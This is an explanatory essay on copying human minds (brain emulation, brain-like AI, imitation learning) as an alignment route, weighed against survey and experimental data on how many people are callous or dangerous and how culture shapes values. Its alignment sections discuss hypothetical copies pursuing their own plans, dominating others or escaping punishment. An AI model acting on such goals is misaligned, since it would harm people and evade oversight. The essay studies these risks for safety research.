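# What natural variation in human values implies for copying human minds as an alignment strategy

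## What would it mean to copy a human mind, and why does human variation matter?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence whose goals and conduct people can live with. Most work on it tries to give good goals to a machine that starts with none in particular. A smaller group of proposals starts with people. Humans are the only general intelligences with a long track record, and the great majority of them never kill or enslave anybody. Engineers might therefore get a safe AI by copying whatever makes people behave this way. But people vary, and a faithful copy of a cruel person would be cruel. To estimate this danger, we need to know how common cruel people are and what made them cruel. The danger also depends on what the engineers copy, because "copying a human mind" covers at least three different projects.

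### Three things to copy

In whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, engineers write software that reproduces the workings of one person's brain, including their memories and character. This person is called the donor. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which reports joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes a copy exact enough to have the donor's goals, behaviour and even speaking voice. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more formal test, repeated in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024). The test uses x(t), the state of a brain and body at time t, which includes the firing of the neurons, the position of the limbs and the wiring that holds the memories. The simulation passes if, given the state x(T₀) at the moment of copying, it predicts x(t) at every later time to within some error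 ε. Nobody knows how small ε must be to preserve the donor's character as well as physical traits such as gait.

Nobody has emulated a human being either. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate a cost of $20–59 trillion for mapping the wiring of one human brain with electron microscopes, though they think newer optical methods could bring that under $1 billion within ten years. An emulation copies someone who is already an adult, which matters for values because there is no childhood left in which they could develop differently.

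Brain-like AI, often called neuromorphic AI in the literature, is a looser kind of copy. It uses the brain's learning methods and some innate human drives (likes and dislikes present before any learning, such as an aversion to pain), but it develops its own beliefs and values from its own experience. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes this proposal from emulation and cites an advocate of each. Eth argued in 2017 that emulation is probably the best path to safe AI, especially if the donors are unusually moral people. Jilk and colleagues argued in the same year for brain-like designs, because people already know a great deal about human drives and could use that knowledge to foresee dangers and plan the machine's upbringing. The standard reply to Jilk is that a partial copy may lack the safeguards of an exact one.

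An imitation learner is a system that learns to predict and reproduce what human demonstrators would do. It copies behaviour, and its internal workings need not resemble a brain. This is the only kind of copying that already exists on a large scale, since a large language model starts out by learning to predict text that people wrote, before its developers train it further. Imitation is attractive for safety because, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it, a system that imitates safe people aims only at outputs that safe people would produce. With this concern in mind, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed a theory of imitation in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and proved error bounds meant to keep events that are unlikely under the demonstrator unlikely under the imitator too. In practice, the demonstrator is hardly ever one carefully vetted person. *Superintelligent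 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers train on almost all the text there is, so they are copying something like a crowd.

### The case for copying people

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, set out the argument for emulation in the form later writers still use. He named three "putative" advantages. People would understand an emulation's abilities better than an unfamiliar AI's, because they have long experience of what human minds can do. The emulation would have human motives. And the takeoff, the climb from human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones, might be slower.

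Bostrom then doubted each of these supposed advantages of emulation. Knowing what an ordinary intellect can do doesn't tell us much about how it will respond once engineers alter it to perform better, and an AI carefully designed to be understandable might be more predictable. Emulation would probably use computing power less efficiently than other kinds of AI, so the world's existing computers would give it less of a sudden boost, but Bostrom found no clear reason to expect a slower takeoff overall. His doubts about motives matter most here. Capturing a person's motives might take a very exact copy, and even a perfect copy might not be much safer: "Humans can be untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel." He hoped that the makers would choose donors of exceptional virtue, but he thought it hard to predict what even such a person would do with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world.

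Mineault and colleagues restate the three reasons with some changes. In their version understanding is mutual, because people and the copy could reason about each other with the same empathy and guesswork people use on one another. They replace Bostrom's point about computing power with one he had made separately, that emulation needs such heavy investment in scanning that outsiders could see it coming. Elsewhere they add that a detailed copy of a brain, if it failed, might at least fail in a human-like way. They also acknowledge that intuitions about people may not carry over to a mind that runs far faster than any person, that human motives include aggression and a taste for power, and that crude early simulations might speed up the building of later ones.

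They answer that emulation need only be safer than the other routes to general AI. That seems the right standard, and it makes the proposal harder to dismiss than Bostrom's remark about cruelty might suggest. A randomly chosen person looks quite safe compared with a machine that cares only about paperclips, Bostrom's stock example of an alien goal.

Developing emulation first also has risks, however. Somebody would presumably still build other kinds of AI later, so the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions, and Bostrom adds their risks together. A push for emulation might also produce brain-like AI before emulation, because engineers can copy pieces of biology without understanding them. By Bostrom's account, brain-like AI would not have human motives by default. He concluded that pursuing emulation first should appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about humanity's chances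 of handling AI directly.

Of the three advantages, the inheritance of human motives matters most to the argument, as one of Bostrom's scenarios shows. The leading project is six months ahead of its rivals and runs its emulations 100,000 times faster than a biological brain, which gives them fifty thousand years of subjective time to work out how to build safe AI. But Bostrom has to assume at the start that the emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned with safety, because emulations with other plans would spend the same fifty thousand years on those.

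Salamon told her audience that emulations are a relatively known quantity and have human values, but that this has downsides, which she illustrated with a picture of soldiers marching. Mineault and colleagues list war, prejudice and failures to cooperate across social boundaries among the downsides, and they doubt that copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would solve the problem. They would rather copy only selected features, such as the robustness of human perception and the capacity to cooperate. This requires knowing which features go with the good behaviour.

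### People as repeated trials

Human variation has so far appeared only as an objection, but it is also the best evidence available about whether the proposals would work. People share nearly the same genetic design and grow up somewhat differently, so billions of people amount to billions of trials of roughly one design for a mind. The spread of their characters shows how reliably that design leads to decent values. An engineer building a new kind of AI has no comparable evidence. The human design would be a terrible thing to put into a powerful machine if one person in three turned out murderous after an ordinary childhood, and a remarkably good bet if only one in a billion did. The true figure is somewhere in between, and psychologists have a century of measurements that bear on it.

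The figure depends on the definition of success, which here is being "benign": not disposed to kill, enslave or dominate others, even when able to. This standard has to be much lower than having ideal values. As Bostrom observes, no ethical theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong about ethics, yet nobody would want to call most of them dangerous for that reason. A benign person can be vain, stingy or confused about morality. The condition "even when able to" is hard to check because most people never get the chance to dominate anyone on a large scale. A count of those who have behaved well will therefore include some who only lacked the opportunity. Some societies have failed to meet even this low standard. Bostrom recalls that slavery had the full support of law and custom in the American South a century and a half before he wrote.

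Suppose a questionnaire measures concern for others, and its scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10. The SD measures spread and is roughly a typical person's distance from the average. A bell curve is the symmetrical hump that tends to appear when many small influences add up. About 68% of people would then score between 40 and 60, and about 2.3% would score below 30, more than two SDs below the average. If everyone below 30 were dangerous and everyone else benign, the human design would produce a dangerous person about one time in 44.

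With a sample of 10,000 people, researchers could already estimate that rate to within about 0.3 of a percentage point. The difficulty is deciding which score counts as dangerous. If the threshold is 20 (three SDs below the average) instead of 30, the failure rate falls to about one in 740. No psychologist can say where on a questionnaire the disposition to enslave people begins. Real traits may also depart from the bell curve at the far ends, where the dangerous people would be.

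The other term is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Suppose a large number of identical twins take the questionnaire. If the correlation between twins is 1, one twin's score is enough to work out the other's exactly, while if it is 0, one score is no help in guessing the other. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, again an invented figure. On a bell curve, the second twin will then be on average half as far from the middle as the first, so the twins of people who score 70 will average 60. Those twins' scores will have an SD of 10 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 8.7 points, and roughly one in 3,800 of them will score below 30.

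All these trials have taken place under human conditions, which limits what anyone can infer from them. The people had bodies and childhoods, lived among others about as strong as themselves, and were mostly subject to policing. Everitt and colleagues report the objection that an emulated brain might be less moral than the original simply because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. The variation among living people shows how the human design performs in ordinary life, but a copy might quite soon be living under other conditions.

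### Which differences matter for which copy

The risk of emulating a person depends on how adults differ. How the donor became kind or callous hardly matters, because the copy includes the result. A project that picked its donor at random would face a 1 in 44 chance of disaster, on the invented figures. Choosing carefully would lower that risk by an amount that depends on how well anyone can judge character. Software is also easy to duplicate, which Salamon gives as the first reason to expect AI to bring rapid change. A million copies would all depend on one choice of donor. If that choice was bad, every copy would start out with the same fault, and there would be no decent majority to restrain the rest, as there can be among a million different people.

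Engineers building brain-like AI settle on one design and grow it, so they need to know how much the results would differ if they grew the same design again. The spread among adults is at best an incomplete measure of this. Identical twins are the closest natural equivalent, and Mineault and colleagues cite them as a reminder that people with the same genes can lead very different lives. In the example, an exact emulation of someone who scores 70 would start at 70, but a new mind grown from the same genetic design would be expected to reach only 60, and might score well below that. It therefore matters a great deal how much of the difference between people comes from their genes, and how upbringing affects them. Each newly grown mind also carries its own risk. If ten projects each grew one independently, at a failure rate of 2.3%, the chance of at least one dangerous mind would be about 21%.

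An imitation learner learns from behaviour that varies both between demonstrators and within one demonstrator from day to day. Suppose that 2.3% of the demonstrators are ruthless, and that the learner behaves in each conversation like one demonstrator picked at random. It will then be ruthless in about 23,000 of every million conversations. A project that emulates one random donor has a good chance of avoiding the worst human traits altogether, but a system that imitates everybody will reproduce them at about the rate they occur in the data, unless its developers filter the data or train the behaviour out afterwards.

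## How much do people in one society differ in moral dispositions?

The 2.3% in these examples is invented. The closest thing to a real figure comes from psychologists' estimates of how many people are psychopaths. Psychopathy is a personality type marked by callousness, manipulation, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Most researchers now treat it as a matter of degree, so a "psychopath" is someone near the top of a scale that includes everyone.

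Psychopathy overlaps with crime but isn't the same thing. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern concept, described people who seemed charming and normal but had hardly any feeling for others, and some of them never broke the law. Psychopathy also differs from antisocial personality disorder, a much more common diagnosis. In *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026) estimate that about a third of people with that diagnosis are also high in psychopathic traits.

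### Counting psychopaths

The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items, such as lack of remorse, as 0, 1 or 2. Totals range from 0 to 40, and most researchers call someone who scores 30 or more a psychopath. A 12-item screening version doesn't require files, and its usual threshold is 18 out of 24. Both versions take a lot of time, so many researchers use self-report questionnaires instead.

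*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. The overall estimate of psychopathy prevalence was 4.5%, but single samples ranged from 0 to 21%. The table gives the average prevalence for different instruments and groups of people. The 95% confidence interval shows roughly how far the true average might be from the estimate.

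| Studies pooled | Prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or its screening version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of companies and other organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

Some of this spread may be real. The 12.9% for organisations fits other evidence that managers score above average, though it comes from three studies with 668 people in total. But much of the spread comes from how the studies define a psychopath. Three of the 15 count anyone who scores above 70 on a scale with an average of 50 and an SD of 10. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference group will always score that high, so two countries that each set their own average would have the same share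 of psychopaths even if people in one were far more callous. Such a study can show that one group scores higher than another, but not how many people are dangerous.

Fixed thresholds are somewhat arbitrary too. According to *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, the PCL-R cut-off for psychopathy is 30 in the United States and 25 in Europe. Of the study's 35 prisoners, one scored at least 30 and five scored at least 25, so the rate of psychopathy in the sample is 3% with the American cut-off and 14% with the European one.

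Two studies of ordinary adults estimated rates well below 4.5%. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population of Great Britain* (Coid, Yang and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 638 people with the screening version and estimated a rate of 0.6% (confidence interval 0.2–1.6%). The rate was this low even though the study used a threshold of 13, which other researchers use for milder, "subclinical" cases.

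Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, gave a 240-item personality questionnaire to 682 people. They turned the main competing theories of psychopathy into six definitions, most of which required a person to be at least one standard deviation from the average on three quarters of the relevant traits. The rate of psychopathy was around 0.55%, or about four people. When they required only 60% of the traits, it rose to around 1.65%. They concluded that claims that society contains very large numbers of psychopaths are alarmist. However, psychology students recruited the sample from their own relatives and friends, which may have left out people who get on badly with their family and friends.

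The two kinds of instrument probably err in opposite directions. Hare developed the PCL-R in prisons. It includes items on juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so it can miss a callous person who has stayed out of trouble. Some questionnaires treat boldness or immunity to stress as signs of psychopathy, so they can flag people who are merely fearless.

*Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this second error. The researchers compared 427 controls with 288 American adults whose average score on a questionnaire of this type was above the 99th percentile. The questionnaire measures boldness, disinhibition and meanness, and only meanness predicted how little people valued the welfare of others. Yet when the researchers interviewed 44 of the high scorers with the screening checklist,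 their average score was 14.3, below the usual threshold of 18. A rate near 1% therefore looks more believable than 4.5% for psychopathy in the strict clinical sense.

### Dangerous people who are not psychopaths

Even an exact count of psychopaths would leave out many people who are not benign. Sanz-García and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which only 27.8% of homicide offenders reached the psychopathy threshold of 30 on the PCL-R. Chinchilla and colleagues report a British study in which people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population and accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years. That is about 30 times the rate per person of everyone else, but everyone else still accounted for 82.5% of the incidents.

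Not all psychopaths attack people. In a study of psychiatric patients that Chinchilla and colleagues also describe, 50% of the psychopathic patients were known to have committed a violent act within a year, compared with 22% of the others.

In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed a broader measure, based on what nine unpleasant traits have in common. The nine include psychopathy, sadism, spitefulness, Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude and a belief that the ends justify the means) and moral disengagement, which the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* describes as a way of thinking that lets people behave unethically without distress. In questionnaires from more than 2,500 people, those who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the rest. The researchers used a statistical model to split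 each score into a part that all nine traits share and a part specific to that trait. They called the shared part D, the dark factor. It is a tendency to pursue one's own advantage while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

D seems closer than psychopathy to what would make a copy dangerous, because it covers people with excellent self-control and a clear conscience who would still hurt others to get what they want. It also affects estimates of how many people are dangerous. Suppose the worst 2% of people on each trait are dangerous. If the nine traits were independent, about 17% of the population would be in the worst 2% on at least one. If the traits coincided completely, the figure would stay at 2%. The real traits partly overlap, so adding up their rates would overstate how many people are dangerous, and looking only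 at psychopathy would understate it. As with any questionnaire score, though, nobody knows how high a person's D score must be before they are dangerous.

### How ordinary people treat strangers

Most of this evidence is self-reported. Economists use the dictator game to observe behavior directly. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money such as $10. The dictator may give any part of it to an anonymous stranger, who has no say in the split. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything.

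Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of these experiments found that dictators gave away 28% on average, but few individuals gave close to that. About 36% gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half, and about 5% gave everything. This distribution is far from a bell curve, so an average and a standard deviation would describe it badly.

Zhang and Ortmann repeated Engel's analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found it robust, except that dictators give substantially less when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player. Someone who gives $2 when the meanest option is to give nothing might give nothing when taking money is also allowed. Some apparent generosity may therefore be reluctance to choose the meanest option.

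Giving also depends on whether dictators are watched and what they know about the recipient. In experiments in the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues kept each dictator's choice secret even from the experimenter, and giving fell by about half. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify the recipient and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52% of the stake.

The games show that ordinary people differ greatly in how much they will give up for a stranger, and that the same person may behave quite differently when nobody can see. They don't show that 36% of people are dangerous. Keeping money that an experimenter has handed over is legal and leaves nobody worse off than before, and many people who would do it would never rob anyone.

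### People who give away a kidney

A few people make large sacrifices for strangers. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of children who become vegetarian on their own initiative, cites an estimate that about 4,000 Americans, or roughly one in 80,000, gave a kidney to someone they didn't know between 2001 and 2022. The psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues have studied such donors as the opposite extreme from psychopaths.

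According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, Marsh's group found that the right amygdala, which helps people recognise and respond to fear, is larger in donors than in controls. Donors also respond more strongly to fearful faces. In psychopaths the amygdala tends to be smaller and the responses weaker. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* compared brain activity when people waited for a painful stimulus with activity when they watched a stranger wait for one. In parts of the brain, the two were more similar in donors than in controls.

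Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. In a social discounting task, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or spouse at number 1 to a near-stranger at number 100. They choose repeatedly between keeping a sum, say $155, and splitting $150 equally with the person at position N. The amount they will give up, v, usually follows the curve v = V₀/(1 + kN), where V₀ is the amount before any discount for distance. k measures how fast generosity fades with distance, and v falls to half of V₀ at N = 1/k.

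In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) gave this task to several kinds of extraordinary altruists. For people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, k was about a quarter of the control group's value. In the study by Nero and colleagues, k for the high-psychopathy group was nearly five times that of controls. The two studies used different samples and hypothetical money, so the exact ratios may not be reliable. Still, the results suggest that donors, psychopaths and everybody else differ along one dimension, roughly how much weight they give other people's welfare.

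People who donate organs to strangers also tend to be generous in other ways. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) compared 65 of these donors with 176 controls. The donors reported giving away 10.5% of their income, against 3.7% for the controls, and spending more than twice as much time volunteering. Rhoads and colleagues found that heroic rescuers, aid workers and most other groups of altruists also scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that includes unwillingness to exploit others for gain.

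*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 controls. The donors were more in favour of helping everyone impartially, but no more in favour of harming some people to benefit a larger number. This is reassuring for anyone worried that people with such strong moral commitments would be willing to sacrifice others for the greater good, though the study only covers answers to questions.

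The rarity of kidney donation to strangers is weak evidence that the underlying disposition is rare. Donors must also be healthy, know that donating to a stranger is possible, and pass a hospital's screening, so a great many equally kind people may never have donated.

### Why there is no single rate

People tend to make themselves look good in self-reports, and those who lie easily can also lie on a questionnaire. Careless answers also distort estimates, especially of rare behaviour. Among the 427 controls in the study by Nero and colleagues, two said that they had committed rape, but five said that a court had convicted them of it. Some may have been innocent, and others may have misread the question or been unwilling to admit the act. In a sample this size, a handful of odd answers can double or halve a rate of 1%.

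Measuring real behaviour avoids some of these difficulties, but experimenters can't offer participants a serious temptation. Someone who shares $10 fairly in a dictator game has passed a very easy test. Rhoads and colleagues chose to study people who had already made a real sacrifice, partly because it would be unethical to ask for one in a laboratory. For the same reason, experimenters also can't give participants a real chance to dominate others for life.

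Criminal records capture behaviour with higher stakes, but they miss most offences. In the high-psychopathy group, 86% of people admitted at least one crime and 32% reported a conviction, compared with 42% and 17% of controls. Many of these crimes were minor, such as drug possession, but 42% of the high scorers admitted assault and only 7% reported a conviction for it.

Moreover, none of these methods can identify people who would do serious harm if they could get away with it, and who behave well only because they can't. Law and reputation deter them, so they don't show up in the statistics. This makes little difference to the people living among them, but a copy of such a person might be hard to punish, and then the disposition would matter a lot.

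### A range for the share who would be unsafe to copy

A reasonable estimate is that 1% to 10% of adults in a country such as Britain or the United States would be unsafe to copy. This is a judgement based on the surveys, not a measurement.

The lower end is about 1%, based on the interview-based studies, which found 0.6% in Britain and 1.2% in the pooled data. It assumes that the PCL-R and its screening version identify the right people, and that everyone below the threshold is benign and would remain so without police or neighbours. It includes the many psychopaths who never seriously hurt anyone, and leaving them out would lower the figure. Counting them as unsafe to copy seems reasonable, because a benign person has to be safe even when able to do harm, and someone who cares nothing for others has little apart from the consequences to hold them back.

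The upper end is about double the 5.4% that questionnaires and other looser instruments give. This assumes that about as many people again either flatter themselves on the questionnaires or behave well only because of law and reputation. The doubling is a guess, but it can be roughly checked against data on assault. If the most psychopathic 5% of adults resemble Nero and colleagues' high scorers and the rest resemble the controls, about 8% of adults have assaulted somebody, and roughly three quarters of those are outside the top 5%. Assault is an imperfect measure, since some of these assaults were presumably drunken fights that reveal no wish to dominate anyone, and some people who would dominate others have never hit anybody.

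A figure far above 10% would need evidence that great power corrupts people who are decent without it. Surveys of people without such power can't settle whether it does, so even the upper end assumes that about nine in ten adults would stay benign if nobody could stop them.

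## How much do values differ between societies?

The range of 1% to 10% applies to adults in a country such as Britain or the United States. Someone with much the same brain could have grown up in the Amazon, or in Mississippi in 1850, and learned quite different ideas about what to share, whom to trust and whom it is acceptable to hurt. Culture here means what people learn from their society, excluding what differs from family to family within it. Comparing societies gives a rough idea of how much values can change when culture changes but the genetic design hardly changes.

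### Money, strangers and lost wallets

Until the 1990s, economists who wanted to measure fairness mostly studied university students, and the students behaved much alike from Pittsburgh to Tokyo. The economists often used the ultimatum game, which is like the dictator game except that the second player can refuse the offer, leaving both players with nothing. A purely selfish second player would accept any amount above zero, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer almost nothing. Students offer 40–45% on average, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

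In 1996 a surprising result came from the Machiguenga, who farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average and refused only one offer, although more than three quarters of the offers were below 30%.

This result led a group of anthropologists and economists to run the game in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005, *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*). The players were anonymous to each other and played once, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to 58%, and in no society did people play entirely as the selfish model predicts. The most generous players were the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who divide each catch among the crew and the wider community by fixed rules. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half,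 perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

Culture seems to explain these differences better than genes do. The Achuar and Quichua live side by side in Ecuador and often marry each other, but the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. The researchers paired them at random, so both groups faced the same risk of refusal. Age, sex, wealth and schooling rarely predicted what an individual would offer.

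How a society made its living predicted its offers better. Offers were higher where people often bought and sold in markets, and where they depended on cooperation with people outside the family. Together these two factors explained 47% of the variance (the square of the SD) in average offers between societies. The researchers ranked the societies on both factors themselves, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

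As a member of the research team explains in Evonomics, the games measure how people behave in brief dealings with strangers over cash, and provide little evidence about generosity to family or loyalty to friends. Someone who makes a low offer isn't necessarily selfish in general, and may be putting relatives and neighbours ahead of a person they will never meet.

In some places, people will pay to hurt those who have been generous to them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a common fund and how many to keep. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens instead of 20, but any one of them could earn more by contributing nothing. In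 one version of the game, players could then pay one token to destroy three of another player's tokens.

Students in all 16 cities punished people who had contributed less than they had, and spent fairly similar amounts on it. Students in Muscat and Athens also spent a lot on punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which students in Boston and Melbourne hardly ever did. Revenge probably explains part of this, because players who had just lost tokens to punishment tended to punish high contributors more in the next round. Punishment of high contributors was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people were readier to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging.

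The effect on cooperation was large. Without punishment, students in Boston and Muscat contributed about equally, averaging 9.3 and 10 tokens out of 20. With punishment, the average was 18 in Boston and 9.9 in Muscat. Someone who had seen only the game without punishment would have thought the two groups equally cooperative.

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), tested honesty outside the laboratory. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries, claiming to have found them in the street. Each wallet contained business cards with the owner's email address, and some also contained about $13 in local money. The share of employees who emailed the owner ranged from 14% to 76% across countries.

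In 38 of the 40 countries, though, employees were more likely to report a wallet if it had money in it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried a larger sum, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with $13 and 72% with $94. Cohn and colleagues attribute this to concern for the owner and a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. If they are right, people have much the same moral psychology in nearly every country studied, even though the rate of honest behaviour varies fivefold.

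Some of the fivefold difference may come from the method. The researchers counted only emails, so an employee who kept the wallet safe until the owner came looking for it scored the same as one who stole it. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China, in a study published in 2023, and found a higher rate of honesty when they counted the wallets that employees had kept safe.

### How much depends on the country

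These differences are large, but people within each country also differ a great deal. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker et al., 2018) compared the two kinds of variation using a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, with a representative sample from each. The survey measured altruism by asking people how willing they were to give to good causes, and how much of an unexpected €1,000, or the local equivalent, they would donate.

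Differences between countries accounted for 12.3% of the variance in altruism, 12% in willingness to return favours, 8.2% in trust, and 7% in willingness to take revenge or punish unfairness. The rest was variation among people in the same country. On these figures, two people from the same country differ in altruism, on average, only about 6% less than two people picked from anywhere in the world.

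Other methods give similar results. In the ultimatum games, a person's group accounted for about 12% of the variance in individual offers. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared three large international surveys that measured values in different ways. Country accounted for a little over 10% of the variance on average, and only conformity seemed to be valued similarly within cultures but differently between them. They concluded that strong claims about culture determining people's values are wrong.

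These percentages are probably too low. If people answer carelessly, or differently from one day to the next, the survey will exaggerate how much individuals in the same country differ. Falk and colleagues note that when people answer a single question of this type twice, the correlation between their answers is typically 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for this would raise the country's share of the variance in altruism to 20–25%. Falk and colleagues are confident that the true figure is below half.

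Differences between countries can matter a great deal even when country accounts for only 12% of the variance. If the 40 countries in the wallet experiment were spread evenly between the lowest and highest reporting rates, country would account for only about 13% of the variance in whether an employee reported a wallet. Yet employees in the top country would be more than five times as likely to report one as employees in the bottom country.

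Modest differences between national averages can also produce large differences at the far end of a bell curve. With 12.3% of the variance between countries, the national averages for altruism have an SD of √0.123, or about 0.35 of the worldwide SD. Suppose one country's average is 0.35 worldwide SDs above the world average, another's is 0.35 below it, and both have the same spread. About 0.6% of people in the first country would score more than two worldwide SDs below the world average, against about 3.9% in the second. If danger is like altruism in this respect, culture could multiply the rate of dangerous people several times, even though most variation is between individuals.

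### What nearly everyone values

Most people's stated priorities are reassuring. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) analysed surveys in which people rated the importance of values such as honesty, wealth and social justice as guiding principles in their lives. It grouped the values into ten types and used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, along with samples of teachers from 56 nations and students from 54.

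The average rankings were similar. Benevolence, which covers helpfulness, honesty, forgiveness and loyalty, came first, followed by self-direction and universalism, which covers equality and justice for everyone. Power came last in all three sets of samples. In 83% of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the worldwide ranking. The main exceptions were the black African samples, in which people put conformity first, though some of the African data were unreliable.

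People may say they value kindness without meaning it. Schwartz and Bardi answer that the ratings correlate with behaviour, such as how people vote and whether they cooperate, and that in Finland and Israel people who try to look good don't rate these values any higher. A more serious limitation is that these results are averages. Power can rank last in every country and still rank first for one person in 50, and that person might be the wrong one to copy.

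Anthropologists' records show a similar consensus. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements on seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that every society teaches its children to support other members of the group because groups can't survive without that support. This explanation would fit these findings too.

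But societies can agree on general values while increasingly disagreeing about what those values require. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used surveys from 76 countries and found that national values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. Values related to tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Genetic change is far too slow to explain this divergence over forty years.

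### Who counts

In Schwartz and Bardi's scheme, benevolence covers the people one lives and works with, while universalism covers everybody, especially people outside one's own group. They explain the lower ranking of universalism by noting that a group can manage without it as long as its members mostly deal with each other. In a conflict with outsiders, it may even threaten the group's unity. The behaviours in the 60 societies need not benefit outsiders either. They include loyalty to the group and courage, both of which warriors might show when burning a neighbouring village.

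A society's ranking of values reveals little about how it treats people, as one of Schwartz and Bardi's 13 national samples shows. The sample that matched the worldwide ranking most closely, with a correlation of 0.97, consisted of employed white people in Midrand, South Africa. Most of them must have grown up under apartheid, which denied the black majority the vote and dictated where they could live. The survey doesn't show what these people thought of apartheid, but white voters had kept the party that built it in power for more than four decades, apparently while holding much the same general values as people elsewhere.

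Slavery in the American South is a harder case for anyone who hopes a human-like mind would be benign by default. The census of 1860 counted nearly four million enslaved people. About a quarter of free families in the slave states owned at least one person, and in Mississippi and South Carolina nearly half did. Owning slaves is about as clear a failure to be benign as there could be, so the failure rate among free families in those two states was close to 50%, without counting those who would have bought slaves if they had had the money.

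Psychopathy can't explain a figure like this. Even if the most callous 10% of free families in Mississippi had all owned slaves, about four in five slaveholding families would have come from the other 90%. We don't have personality tests for these people, but there were far too many of them for most to have been abnormal for their time, let alone psychopaths. They could love their children, deal honestly with their neighbours and give to their church while buying and selling human beings.

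The census figures may exaggerate how many people were disposed to enslave others. Some owners had inherited slaves, and several states had made it difficult to free them. The owners also had almost total power over their victims, so power may explain their behavior as much as culture does. Some people raised in the same culture rejected slavery, including Sarah and Angelina Grimké, who grew up in a slaveholding family in Charleston and became well-known abolitionists. Enslaved people, who made up more than half of Mississippi's population, knew without being told that slavery was wrong.

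But these points don't bring the failure rate anywhere near 1%. Selfishness must have made it easier to believe in slavery, since the owners profited from it, but selfish people in Mississippi today don't own slaves. Laws and beliefs about who has rights have changed enormously in the six or so generations since 1860, while the genetic design has hardly changed.

### What the human design leaves open

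The evidence suggests that people almost everywhere learn to care about those close to them, to return favours and to think badly of thieves. These attitudes seem to arise fairly reliably from human nature and ordinary social life. How far people extend them to outsiders is much less reliable, and depends heavily on what their society teaches about outsiders and whether its institutions make it safe to treat strangers well. The wallet experiment is consistent with this, because honesty was more common in countries whose values emphasise moral rules that apply beyond one's own group.

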